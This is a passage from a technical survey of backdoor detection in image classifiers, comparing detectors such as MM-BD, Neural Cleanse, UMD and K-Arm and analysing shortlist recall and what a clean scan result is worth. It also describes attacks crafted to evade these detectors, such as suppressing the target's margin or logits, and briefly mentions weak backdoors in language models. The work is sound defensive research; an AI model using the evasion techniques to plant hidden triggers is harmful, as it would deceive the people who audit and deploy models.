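Later tests of MM-BD were less favourable. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran it on 280 backdoored and 44 clean TinyImageNet models with all 200 classes. MM-BD caught 20% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 15.9% of the clean ones. The average time was 1,810 seconds (about 30 minutes), and a vision transformer, a larger kind of network, took at least an hour and a half.

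Yu, Yin and colleagues compared MM-BD with their own detector, but they retuned MM-BD's threshold for each combination of dataset and network. Their benchmark also had far more kinds of attack and several network designs, whereas the original TinyImageNet test had one of each. *ArcGen* (2025) reports that MM-BD's area under the ROC curve on ten-class ImageNet models ranges from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94, depending on the network. The 90% result on TinyImageNet is therefore weak evidence of how well MM-BD would work on an unfamiliar model.

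The number of source classes also matters more than the first tests suggested. Yang and colleagues, who refine the margin with a penalty on the target's normal features, also tested plain MM-BD on backdoors planted with as few poisoned pictures as possible. For a small patch on CIFAR-10, with 0.1% of the training pictures mislabelled, MM-BD detected 82% of all-to-one backdoors and 66% of single-source ones. When the attacker also put the patch on correctly labelled pictures of other classes, MM-BD detected 40%. Although MM-BD can be run without knowing the source classes, its success seems to depend on the trigger affecting many of them.

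An attacker who controls the training can also reduce the target's margin directly. In one CIFAR-10 attack, Wang, Xiang and colleagues lowered the target's margin while raising those of the other nine classes. MM-BD failed to detect the backdoor, which still worked on 96% of pictures. This attack takes more computation as the number of classes grows, because the attacker has to find every class's largest margin repeatedly during training. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 642 minutes, compared with 62 minutes for an attack that lowered only the target's margin. At its strongest setting, the simpler attack also evaded MM-BD, but the backdoor then worked less often.

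### One search for all targets

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, remove the target from the objective as well. If a trigger sends every picture to the same class, the model's outputs for all triggered pictures must be nearly identical, whichever class that is. Their Scalable Trojan Scanner therefore looks for a patch that makes the outputs alike. It minimises

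Σ ‖p(x′_j) − p(x′_k)‖₂ + λ · Σ α

where the first sum runs over all pairs of different pictures j and k, p(x′) is the list of class probabilities for a picture with the patch added, and α is the opacity of each patch pixel. The second term keeps the patch small and faint. Because no target class appears in the formula, one search replaces K searches.

The scanner then counts how many of the patched pictures go to each class and calculates the entropy of the result:

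entropy = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share that goes to class i. The entropy is 0 if all the pictures go to one class and 5.43 if they are spread evenly over 43 classes. The scanner reports a backdoor if the entropy is below the highest value possible for a trigger that works on at least 99% of pictures. This threshold is 0.135 for 43 classes and would be only 0.18 for 1,000, so it hardly depends on the number of classes.

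The scanner made no errors on 50 backdoored and 50 clean models for each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The clean traffic-sign models had entropies of at least 4.85, and the backdoored ones at most 0.011. The gap was so wide that the exact threshold made no difference, but it could matter for a weaker backdoor. With 43 classes, a trigger that works on 95% of pictures can have an entropy of up to 0.56, which the scanner would classify as clean.

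Harikumar and colleagues describe the computation their scanner needs as constant in the number of classes. As evidence, they report that scanning ten traffic-sign models took about 2 hours, compared with more than 9 hours for *Neural Cleanse*. The scanner was about 4.5 times as fast, but it runs one search per model where *Neural Cleanse* runs 43, so each of its searches must take nearly ten times as long. They timed only 43-class models, so the experiment can't show how the time changes with the number of classes.

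In theory, the number of searches stays constant as K grows, but each search takes more work. The pictures have to come from many classes, because a set containing only stop signs would produce similar outputs without any patch. If the defender uses one picture per class, each step takes K passes through the network. The number of picture pairs grows with the square of K, to 499,500 for 1,000 classes, but comparing two lists of probabilities takes much less arithmetic than running a picture through a large network. The scanner should therefore scale better than a method that runs a search for each target on pictures of all the other classes.

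The scanner can detect only all-to-one backdoors. If a trigger worked only on stop signs, predictions for the other 42 classes would not change, and the entropy would fall only from 5.43 to 5.38. The defender also can't compare triggers across classes, as *Neural Cleanse* does to judge whether one is unusual. In a model with many classes, a natural trigger that works on nearly every input would look exactly like a backdoor, although none of the 100 clean models had such a trigger.

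HTell, a detector by Yu, Yin and colleagues, also checks all target classes at once and needs no optimisation. It feeds random feature vectors into the network's final layers and checks whether one class gets unusually high probabilities. On TinyImageNet, it caught 99.4% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the clean ones, taking about 15 milliseconds per model. Like DFBScanner, it needs models already known to be backdoored or clean to choose its settings, in this case 485 backdoored and 85 clean ones. Yu, Yin and colleagues also give no separate results for backdoors with a single source class.

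### When the defender supplies the list of targets

Searching once per target still takes a long time if there are many possible targets and each search is slow. *CLIP-Inspector* avoids this by assuming the defender has a list of suspected target classes. It examines versions of CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space and assigns each picture to the label whose text lies closest. Companies often adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the text around each label. A dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in that network.

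For each listed label, the detector searches for a faint perturbation that makes the classifier assign that label to about 1,000 unrelated pictures, then measures how often it succeeds on other pictures. It combines this success rate with how easy the search was and reports a backdoor if one label stands out from the rest. The pictures don't belong to any of the listed classes, so the detector doesn't have to choose source classes. The method suits backdoors meant to work on any picture.

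The tests covered ten datasets, with one clean and four backdoored models for each. The detector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.973. Its three errors were on the datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, where the classes are hard to tell apart. A scan of 50 labels took less than an hour on an A100 GPU, compared with six hours for *Neural Cleanse* and eight for Tao and colleagues' optimiser.

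These results depend on the target being on the list. Even for ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the list had only 50, and the researchers made sure that the true target was one of them. A random list of 50 would include it 5% of the time. They didn't test a list without the target. But in backdoored models from four datasets, the recovered perturbation worked on 91% of pictures for the true target and on about 5% for the other labels. This suggests that, without the target on the list, the detector would probably pass the model as clean. If it did raise an alarm, it would name the wrong class.

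A defender with no reason to suspect particular labels would have to scan them all. Scanning all 1,000 in one list would be slow because this form of prompt tuning adjusts the text for each picture, so the text model must run on every label for every picture. Compared with a list of 50, there would be 20 times as many searches, each with 20 times as much text to process, which could take up to 400 hours. Splitting the labels into 20 lists of 50 would take at most 20 hours, but each list would add another chance of a false alarm. The detector wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models. If that rate held for every list and the lists were independent, a clean model would be flagged on at least one of the 20 lists 88% of the time.

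## Backdoors that use many class pairs at once

Most of the detectors described so far assume that a backdoor has one target class, and they look for a class that differs from the rest. An attacker can break this assumption by using many targets. The attacker can give each target its own trigger, so that the classifier labels any sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit and any sign with a blue one as "no entry". Alternatively, the attacker can use a single trigger and let the target depend on the source class, as in an all-to-all backdoor. A detector first searches for triggers and then compares the ones it finds, and the two designs cause problems at different stages.

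### Several triggers, each with its own target

Wang and colleagues planted several triggers with different colour patterns in the same traffic-sign model, each with its own target. The outlier test in *Neural Cleanse* became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still recovered the correct trigger for every target, and the planted targets all had smaller masks than the other classes. In other models, the test was reliable with up to 3 of the 10 handwritten digits as targets, 24 of 65 people in one face-recognition model and 375 of 1,283 in YouTube Face.

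The comparison fails because the anomaly index measures each mask's size against the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of all the mask sizes. Extra targets lower the median and increase the MAD, so each target looks less unusual. Suppose the mask sizes of clean classes follow a normal distribution, and every planted target's mask size lies three standard deviations below their mean.

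| Planted targets among 43 classes | Anomaly index of each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 2.0 |
| 13 | 1.3 |

The rule flags a class only if it scores above 2, so by this calculation it starts to fail at about eight targets, as it did in the experiment. If more than half the classes are targets, the median mask belongs to a target. The clean classes' masks then look abnormally large, and the rule doesn't flag large masks.

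A defender can work around this failure by examining the recovered triggers, which Wang and colleagues suggest doing by eye. They also repaired a traffic-sign model in which all 43 classes were targets by retraining it on correctly labeled pictures that carried the recovered triggers. This reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

Having more targets also makes a shortlist more likely to contain one. A random list of 100 YouTube Face classes would include about 29 of 375 targets, and Popovic and colleagues point out that finding a single backdoor is enough to reject a model. The difficulty is deciding whether the model has a backdoor, because about 29% of the random classes that a defender uses as a reference would also be targets.

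### One trigger with many targets

The search can also fail when the backdoor uses a single trigger. In an all-to-all backdoor on traffic signs, the sticker sends only one of the 42 possible source classes to any given target. A search that pools all the sources therefore needs a large mask for every target, as it does for a single-source backdoor. Harikumar and colleagues' scanner, which searches for a patch that sends all pictures to one class, would not flag the sticker either, because the stickered pictures would still be spread evenly over 43 classes and their entropy would stay at 5.43.

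Ranking the classes doesn't help much either when every class is a target. In all-to-all models, Yu and colleagues found anomalies in the final-layer parameters of every class.

In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured how well six defences removed single-trigger backdoors from CIFAR-10 models. With one target, every defence, including *Neural Cleanse*, cut the attack success rate from 97.4% to about 12% or less. With five targets and fewer poisoned pictures, *Neural Cleanse* reduced it only from 85.3% to 79.4%. These tests measured repair, so they don't show how often *Neural Cleanse* would have flagged the models. Wang, Tian and colleagues ran this part of the study only on CIFAR-10 because *Neural Cleanse* needed too much computation on their datasets with 100 and 200 classes.

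Searching pair by pair solves the pooling problem. Most of the pairs it compares are also clean, because an all-to-all backdoor uses only K of the K(K − 1) pairs, or 11% with ten classes and 2.4% with 43. The remaining obstacle is that some clean pairs have natural triggers as small as the planted one.

### Testing each trigger on the other pairs

UMD, the detector of Xiang, Xiong and Li, relies on the backdoor's class pairs sharing a trigger to tell planted triggers from natural ones. If one sticker makes a classifier label stop signs as "30 km/h" and yield signs as "no entry", a trigger inverted for the first pair should also work for the second. A natural trigger that turns "50 km/h" into "80 km/h" would not be expected to work for other pairs.

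UMD begins by inverting a trigger for every class pair. It then tests each trigger on all the other pairs. For pairs a and b, the transferability is

T(a→b) = share of clean pictures from b's source that the model assigns to b's target when they carry a's trigger

The scores in the two directions can differ, so 90 pairs give 90 × 89 = 8,010 scores, and 1,806 pairs give about 3.26 million. A 1,000-class model would have nearly a trillion. Computing these scores requires no optimisation, and one pass through the network gives a triggered picture's result for every target. With ten pictures per class, the 1,000-class model would need about 10 billion passes. At an assumed 5,000 pictures per second, they would take 23 days, compared with years for the inversions.

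Next, UMD looks for a group of pairs whose triggers work on one another but not on outsiders. It gives each possible group the score

H = lowest average transferability between any member and the other members − highest average transferability from the members to any outside pair

where the first average covers both directions. As in any single-trigger attack, no two members may have the same source. Suppose the scores for three traffic-sign pairs are as follows, and transferability to all other pairs is close to zero.

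| Trigger inverted for | Tested on stop → 30 | Tested on yield → no entry | Tested on 50 → 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop → 30 | – | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Yield → no entry | 0.8 | – | 0.2 |
| 50 → 80 | 0.0 | 0.1 | – |

For the group of two planted pairs, the average between members is 0.85 and the average to the outside pair is 0.15, so H is 0.70. Adding the natural pair lowers H to about 0.1, because that pair's average with the other two is 0.1. Without the second term, the search would tend to pick only the two pairs with the strongest mutual transfer and miss the rest of the backdoor.

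Trying every possible group would take too long, so UMD starts with two pairs that transfer well and repeatedly adds the pair that gives the highest H. It then keeps the group size with the best score. UMD runs this search from five starting points.

This procedure always returns a group, even for a clean model, so UMD still has to check whether the group's triggers are abnormally small. Writing z for trigger size, it calculates

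r = (median of 1/z in the group − median of 1/z outside it) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD outside it)

The MAD excludes the group's pairs, so a backdoor with many pairs can't escape detection by increasing it, as it can in *Neural Cleanse*. Taking the group's median also prevents a single natural trigger from causing an alarm.

The threshold for r rises with the number of outside pairs. It is set so that the largest of that many independent normal values would exceed it 5% of the time. This gives a threshold of about 3.2 with ten classes, 4.0 with 43 and 5.3 with 1,000. UMD therefore corrects for the number of comparisons, but like the pairwise detector's Gamma test, it relies on the far tail of an assumed distribution.

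### When transferability is guaranteed to help

Xiang, Xiong and Li prove that a trigger inverted for one backdoor pair transfers at least as well to another backdoor pair as to a clean pair. The proof requires ideal conditions, in which the attack succeeds perfectly, the classifier makes as few errors as possible on the triggered pictures, and the inversion finds an optimal trigger that works equally well for the other backdoor pairs.

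Real attacks and inversions fall short of this. Some of the attacks in their experiments succeeded on only 78% of pictures, and inverted triggers often differ from the originals. The theorem also doesn't cover transfer between two clean pairs, which could cause a false alarm. They observe that triggers inverted from many pictures can pick up real features of the target class and then work on other clean pairs with the same target. UMD can therefore do better with fewer pictures.

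### How well UMD works

Xiang, Xiong and Li tested UMD on 280 backdoored models, each triggered by either a patch or a faint perturbation. The table compares detection rates for all-to-one and all-to-all backdoors. In the all-to-all backdoors, every class had a different, randomly chosen target. MNTD is a detector trained on example models with and without backdoors.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, all-to-one / all-to-all | Traffic signs, all-to-one / all-to-all | Imagenette, all-to-one / all-to-all |
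|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 55% / 30% | 85% / 35% | 85% / 15% |
| Pairwise detector | 55% / 45% | 65% / 55% | 60% / 0% |
| ABS | 90% / 20% | 35% / 10% | 100% / 70% |
| MNTD | 45% / 0% | 25% / 0% | 55% / 40% |
| K-Arm | 100% / 45% | 100% / 75% | 90% / 80% |
| UMD | 90% / 95% | 95% / 100% | 90% / 100% |

Every other detector did worse on all-to-all backdoors, while UMD did slightly better. Averaged over five kinds of attack, UMD detected 91% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10, 91% on traffic signs and 85% on Imagenette, which is 4 to 17 percentage points more than K-Arm, the best of the others. K-Arm may have benefited from its size limit, which stays the same when there are more targets. UMD wrongly flagged four of 30 clean models (13%), more than the intended 5%, although 30 models are too few to measure this rate well.

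When UMD detected a backdoor, it usually identified most of its class pairs. On average, it found 88% to 100% of them on CIFAR-10, 72% to 90% on traffic signs and 65% to 96% on Imagenette, depending on the attack. In CIFAR-10 models with two to ten backdoor pairs, retraining on the pairs UMD had found reduced the average attack success rate to 11.2% or less.

The main benefit of the clustering was fewer false alarms. On ten clean CIFAR-10 models, a version that used only trigger size flagged all ten. A second version, which also required each suspicious pair to have high transferability with at least one other pair but didn't form groups, flagged six. The full method flagged one. All three detected at least 90% of the backdoored models.

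Xiang, Xiong and Li also tested UMD on attacks that should be harder for it to detect, using ten CIFAR-10 models for each. UMD detected all ten models whose trigger varied from picture to picture and six of the ten with a clean-label attack. To handle several triggers at once, they extended UMD to select five groups instead of one. In ten models with three triggers each, it found 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly reported two groups.

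UMD detected eight of ten single-pair backdoors, even though it works by grouping pairs. It had pairs to group because the trigger also worked on some other source classes, in some cases more than 80% of the time. An attacker can train away much of this collateral damage, so the eight detections are little evidence that UMD would detect a carefully built single-pair backdoor.

### UMD selects pairs after the search

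UMD shortlists suspicious pairs only after inverting a trigger for every pair, which takes about 2.5 hours for a traffic-sign model. The shortlist makes detection more accurate but doesn't reduce the number of inversions. Xiang, Xiong and Li suggest speeding up the search with K-Arm's warm-up or L-RED's class weights. L-RED may be a poor fit for all-to-all backdoors, because each target has only one source and the weights have difficulty converging on a single source in a large model.

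A low-compute filter before the inversions could work better for these backdoors than for single-pair ones. Suppose it keeps each true pair with only 10% probability, independently of the others. It would then miss a single-pair backdoor 90% of the time. An all-to-all backdoor in the traffic-sign model has 43 pairs, so at least one would pass the filter 99% of the time, and at least two, the minimum for measuring transfer between pairs, would pass 94% of the time. But the filter's errors would probably be correlated, since a backdoor that leaves a weak trace in one pair may do so in all of them.

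### Judging each class on its own

Another solution is to stop comparing classes. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) starts with models that have only two classes, too few for an outlier test. Its statistic, expected transferability (ET), measures transfer between images, whereas UMD measures it between class pairs.

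For a two-class model, the detector takes one picture from the class that is not the suspected target. It finds a very small change that flips this picture to the target, then tests the same change on other pictures of the same class. Different starting points can give different changes, so the detector repeats the search until four runs in a row flip no additional pictures. ET is the average share of other pictures that at least one of these changes flips.

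The threshold is ½ for every model. To see why, take two random pictures. Let M be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases the transfer works in one direction only, and both directions are equally likely, so

ET = M + ½(1 − M − N) = ½ + ½(M − N)

ET is therefore above ½ exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. In a clean model, the smallest change that flips one picture is usually specific to that picture, so N is large. With a backdoor, the search can find the trigger from either picture, so M is large. The formula always holds, but the claim that N exceeds M in clean models is empirical. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis prove it only for a simplified linear classifier.

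On two-class models made from six datasets, the method correctly identified every target in 239 of 250 backdoored models when the search matched the type of trigger. Many of these models had two backdoors, one towards each class. Among 145 clean models, the search for faint perturbations raised no false alarms and the search for patches raised 14.

For models with more classes, the method pools the pictures from all classes except the suspected target. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tested this on nine backdoored models and three clean ones. The table gives the highest ET of any class. STL-10 is a dataset of photographs in ten classes.

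| Dataset | One backdoor | Two backdoors | Three backdoors | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| STL-10 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.004 |

The threshold of ½ separates all nine backdoored models from the clean ones, and adding backdoors does not move the highest value closer to the threshold. But the highest value shows only that the detector would have flagged the model, not whether it would have found all three targets. The clean CIFAR-100 model had a much higher highest value than the other clean models. With one model per dataset, this could be chance, but the highest value over more classes would tend to be larger, and a fixed threshold doesn't correct for that.

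Pooling also makes this version unsuitable for a single trigger with many targets. Suppose a fraction q of the pooled pictures comes from source classes, and changes transfer only between those pictures. ET is then about q², which exceeds ½ only if q is above 71%. In an all-to-all backdoor with ten classes, each target has one source among the nine other classes, so q is 1/9 and ET would be about 0.01. The defender would have to calculate ET for each class pair instead.

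Judging each class separately still leaves a long search. With one picture per class, a 1,000-class model has 999,000 combinations of a starting picture and a target. Each combination needs at least four searches, though a search on one picture takes less computation than an ordinary inversion.

### When every class is a target

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned models so that an attacker could make them predict any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a different trigger for each class. With patch triggers, the attack succeeded 80% to 96% of the time, depending on how many training images they poisoned. Accuracy on clean images was 68.9%, compared with 68.5% for an unpoisoned model, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor.

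They tried to repair these models with *Neural Cleanse*, which lowered the attack success rate by 10 percentage points in the model with the fewest poisoned pictures and by less than half a point in the other two. They explain that a test that looks for one unusual class is poorly suited to a backdoor that targets every class.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Ordinary retraining on clean pictures, which involves no comparison between classes, lowered the success rate by almost the same amounts, 9.8, 1.0 and 0.2 points. The models may have been hard to repair. The search may also have been too short, with only 200 optimisation steps per class. Schneider and colleagues don't report how often *Neural Cleanse* flagged a model or how large its triggers were, so the search, the comparison or the repair could have failed.

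A later attack of the same kind provides more direct evidence about detection. *IU* (2026) describes models with faint triggers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and reports tests with two detectors that examine whole models. One of them, MM-BD, looks for a class with an unusually large margin and flags the model if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Share of training pictures poisoned | Attack success rate | MM-BD p-value |
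|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 72.0% | 0.075 |
| 0.39% | 85.8% | 0.120 |
| 0.62% | 93.8% | 0.129 |

MM-BD classified all three models as clean, and the p-value rose as the backdoor became more effective. This may be because poisoning raised the margins of all classes together, so that none stood out. However, MM-BD also did badly in Yu, Yin and colleagues' tests on TinyImageNet, so the number of targets may not be the main reason it failed here. The other detector, BARBIE, counts how often a model violates limits derived from clean models, and flags the model at five violations. The three models had two, three and four, so they passed too, though the count rose with the share of poisoned pictures.

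These results cover three models, and the detectors were run on the new attack, not on Schneider and colleagues' original. Neither paper reports testing UMD or expected transferability. Expected transferability seems better suited to a model in which every class has its own trigger, because it needs no clean classes for comparison. UMD would have to invert triggers for all 999,000 pairs and then find up to 1,000 separate groups of pairs, one for each trigger.

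## How a shortlist misses a backdoor, and what a clean result is worth

A detector that works from a shortlist has to get two things right. The ranking step must put the true class pair on the list, and the inversion must then expose the backdoor. The probability of detection is therefore

P(detected) = P(true pair is on the shortlist) × P(detected, given that it is on the shortlist)

The first factor is shortlist recall. If recall is 0.6 and the detector catches 90% of the backdoors whose pair it examines, it catches 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all backdoors. Perfect inversion would raise this only to 60%, because no later step can restore a pair that the ranking discarded. Every further filter adds another factor. If their errors are independent, three filters that each keep the true pair 90% of the time will together keep it about 73% of the time.

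A full scan would also miss some of the backdoors that a shortlist misses. Suppose a defender examines 100 backdoored models using a shortlist and catches 54, and a full scan would have caught those 54 and another 16. Shortlisting then loses 16 detections, even though the true pair was off the list in 40 models. The pairs that a ranking drops often have triggers that are large or slow to shrink, so a full scan would probably miss many of them too.

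### What "no backdoor found" means

The value of a clean result depends on the detection probability, how often the detector flags clean models, and how likely a backdoor was before the test. Suppose 5% of models have a backdoor and the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 500 have a backdoor, and 9,025 of the 9,500 clean models pass.

| Detection probability | Backdoored models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a model that passed has a backdoor |
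|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 9,075 | 0.6% |
| 54% | 230 | 9,255 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 475 | 9,500 | 5% |

If the detector catches 90% of backdoored models, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 180, but with the shortlist the chance falls only to about 1 in 40. The detector in the last row flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones, so its clean results carry no information.

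In general, if π is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, d the detection probability and a the false-alarm rate, the chance that remains after a clean result is

π(1 − d) ÷ [ π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − a) ]

Nobody knows π, the share of models that have a backdoor, for models in ordinary use. If it were half, as in TrojAI, a model with a clean result would still have about a 10% chance of having a backdoor if the detector catches 90% of them, and about a 33% chance if it catches 54%.

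A clean result also changes which kind of backdoor is most likely. Suppose 4% of models have an all-to-one backdoor and 1% have a source-specific one, and the detector catches 90% of the all-to-one backdoors but only 20% of the source-specific ones. Of the models that pass, about 0.4% have an all-to-one backdoor and 0.9% have a source-specific one. The source-specific share of backdoors rises from a fifth before the scan to two thirds among the models that pass.

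### Misses by chance

The ranking depends partly on chance factors such as the optimiser's starting point and the choice of clean pictures. In Shen and colleagues' TrojAI sample, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of models after the warm-up.

Repeating the ranking helps if it misses the true pair by chance. With a recall of 0.6 in each run and independent misses, two runs combined would include the true pair 84% of the time, and three runs 94%. If the misses come from a fixed property of the model, recall stays at 0.6 however often the defender repeats the ranking. Running it two or three times with different pictures gives some idea of which is the case. Chance plays a large part if the lists differ a lot. If they agree, another run would add little, but the true pair may still be missing from all of them.

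Chance accounts for more of a shortlist's success when the backdoor leaves a weak trace. Arazzi and Nocera varied the share of poisoned training pictures in CIFAR-10 models and let their method lengthen its list of suspected targets when its two signals disagreed. The list included the true target in 96% of models with 20% of the pictures poisoned, 79% with 5% poisoned, and 42% with 1% poisoned, although by then the list had grown from an average of 1.8 classes to 3.1. A random list of that length would include the target 31% of the time. Arazzi and Nocera tested only 24 models at each of the lower rates, but the trend is clear, so recall measured on heavily poisoned models probably overstates recall against an attacker who poisons few pictures.

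### Misses from a wrong assumption

A detector that assumes the wrong kind of trigger or the wrong set of source classes will usually fail in the same way on every run. *BEAGLE* measured the effect on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each type of attack. The table shows the share of models that each scanner classified correctly. Nashville and Toaster are photo filters that change the whole picture, and the WaNet attack warps it.

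| Scanner | All-to-one patch | Source-specific patch | Nashville | Toaster | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, set for patches | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, set for filters | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Scanners built by *BEAGLE* | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

A detector that called every model clean would score 50%. *Neural Cleanse* scores little better than that except on the all-to-one patches it was designed to detect. Configuring ABS to detect filter triggers raises its score on the Nashville filter by 22 percentage points but lowers its score on source-specific patches by 25.

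A defender could run a scanner once with each setting and flag the model if any run raises an alarm. *BEAGLE* points out that this works only if one of the settings suits the attack. Running several settings also adds false alarms. If six independent settings each flag 5% of clean models, 26% of clean models would be flagged at least once.

The scanners in the last row relied on examples of the attack, which a buyer would not have. *BEAGLE* starts from pictures that already carry triggers, ten for each attacked model in these experiments. It separates each picture into a clean version and a trigger, groups similar triggers, and restricts the search to triggers like those. The row therefore shows how much knowing about the attack helps a scanner.

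K-Arm's results depended on such knowledge too. On patch triggers from TrojAI round 2, *BEAGLE* reports that K-Arm with its public settings caught 98 of 276 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10 of 551 clean ones. With settings adapted to what the organisers had announced about the attacks, it caught 182 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 21 clean ones. If 5% of models had a backdoor, a model that K-Arm judged clean would still have a 3.3% chance of containing one with the public settings, and a 1.8% chance with the adapted settings.

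A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still fail this way. In *BEAGLE*'s tests of more complex attacks on CIFAR-10, ABS wrongly flagged at most one of 30 clean models, but it missed 25 of 30 WaNet backdoors and 29 of 30 planted with SIG, an attack that overlays a faint wave pattern. On traffic signs it missed all 30 SIG backdoors, so a clean result there was no evidence that a model was free of that attack.

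The shortlist may not have caused these misses. ABS first selects suspicious neurons and then searches for a trigger, and either step can fail. On the SIG models for CIFAR-10, the triggers it recovered from backdoored models worked on 47% of pictures on average, compared with 55% for those from clean models. A longer list of neurons would help only if the search could recover wave-pattern triggers like SIG's. In Shen and colleagues' example, where the true neuron ranked 134th, the trigger was a patch. If it had been a wave pattern, the search might have failed even with that neuron on the list.

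Clean-label attacks break another assumption, that the attacker mislabeled some training pictures. Arazzi and Nocera tested their two signals against one such attack, Narcissus, on four kinds of CIFAR-10 network. In three of the four, neither signal ranked the true target first. Their lengthened lists, which held two to four of the ten classes, included the target for three of the four networks. That is weak evidence of a useful ranking, because random lists of the same lengths would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

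Detectors also tend to assume that a backdoor has one target and that its trigger nearly always works. Backdoors with many targets can defeat any test that looks for a single unusual class. Reese and colleagues describe tests on weak backdoors, whose triggers often fail, but only in language models. For models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones. Results varied widely on 12 larger language models, and one detector that had been perfect on strong backdoors did little better than guessing on weak ones.

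### Misses by design

An attacker who knows how the defender ranks candidates can try to keep the true pair off the shortlist. Shen and colleagues tested this against K-Arm's logit filter, which keeps classes that score high on clean pictures. They trained CIFAR-10 models (ten, by their description) to score the backdoor's target class lower on clean pictures, and varied how strongly they suppressed it.

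| Suppression of the target's score | Clean accuracy | Detected by K-Arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 100% |
| Weak | 78.1% | 100% |
| Medium | 71.4% | 70% |
| Strong | 65.5% | 40% |
| Extreme | 35.4% | backdoor no longer worked |

The filter can clearly fail against an attacker who targets it, but the measured rates are rough because there are so few models. If there were ten models at each setting, a measured rate of 40% would be compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%.

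Shen and colleagues stress that evasion damaged the model. Whether this would deter an attacker depends on what the buyer can compare the model with. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, 71% would look suspicious. A buyer who commissioned a model for a new task may have no such reference. Testing the model on 500 pictures would measure its accuracy to within about four percentage points, but the buyer wouldn't learn that the same network could have reached 80% without the suppression.

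The trade-off might also be less severe for a more skilful attacker. Even without suppression, these models reached only 80.0% accuracy, far below the usual standard, so they are weak evidence of the smallest loss of accuracy that evasion requires.

Later tests of K-Arm by other groups mostly use standard attacks. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports that K-Arm classified 65.9% of models correctly on average over five datasets, ranging from 72% on traffic signs to 58.3% on CIFAR-100. This is far below its TrojAI results, so K-Arm can apparently miss many backdoors that were not designed to evade it. The result doesn't show how much evasion lowers accuracy.

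Attacks on other detectors suggest that an attacker can evade detection without giving up much. Yu and colleagues hid most backdoors from DFBScanner with only a moderate loss of attack success. Reese and colleagues' GRASP attack evades gradient-based trigger inversion without making the backdoor less stealthy. Because GRASP works against the inversion itself, a defender could shortlist the true pair and still miss the backdoor.

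Making a backdoor harder to detect can make it easier to remove. Arazzi and Nocera tried to build backdoors that would escape their own detector, and found that brief retraining on clean pictures erased nearly all the ones that escaped. The exception was a backdoor whose trigger covered the whole picture. Its success rate swung between 0% and 100% during retraining. A buyer with enough clean pictures could therefore retrain a model even after a clean result, though this might make it less accurate.

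### How to measure recall

To measure recall, a researcher needs many models with a known backdoor. The researcher runs only the ranking step on each one and notes the rank of the true pair. Recall for a shortlist of m pairs is the share of models in which that rank is m or better. Suppose the true pair has these ranks in ten 1,000-class models:

1, 3, 8, 40, 220, 700, 1,900, 6,000, 45,000, 310,000

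With these invented ranks, shortlists of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs have recalls of 60%, 80% and 90%. At the 4.3 minutes per pair that Tao and colleagues measured on ImageNet, examining them would take about 3, 30 and 300 days. A defender could use a real list of ranks to choose a shortlist length in the same way. A detection rate alone would not be enough, because it depends on both recall and the quality of the inversion.

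Arazzi and Nocera report a similar measurement, but they rank target classes instead of pairs. On models with 10 to 100 classes, their method ranked the true target first in 86.7% of cases and in the top three in 94.3%. The figures were 79.6% and 88.2% for K-Arm, and 35.1% and 43.2% for *Neural Cleanse*.

The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. K-Arm ranked the true target first in every traffic-sign model, but in only half of the CIFAR-100 models with each of three networks. The stated margins of error imply about six models for each combination, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, a buyer with a 100-class model would be wrong to rely on the overall 79.6%. A list of three is also much more selective with 100 classes, where it covers 3% of the candidates, than with ten, where it covers 30%.

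Recall can fall sharply as the number of classes grows. Arazzi and Nocera applied their ranking rule to two TinyImageNet models with 200 classes, and the true target ranked 180th in one and 132nd in the other. A shortlist of half the classes would have missed both. After they adjusted two settings, the targets ranked first and second. But they apparently knew the targets when they adjusted the settings, so the better ranks are weak evidence of how the rule would perform on an unfamiliar model.

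Accuracy figures by class count are no substitute for recall, because accuracy also depends on false alarms and can rise while recall falls. In one TrojAI image round, Reese and colleagues found that successful detectors averaged 76% accuracy on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more. In an earlier round, one team's detectors had more trouble with few classes and another's with many, a difference the organisers attributed to the teams' methods.

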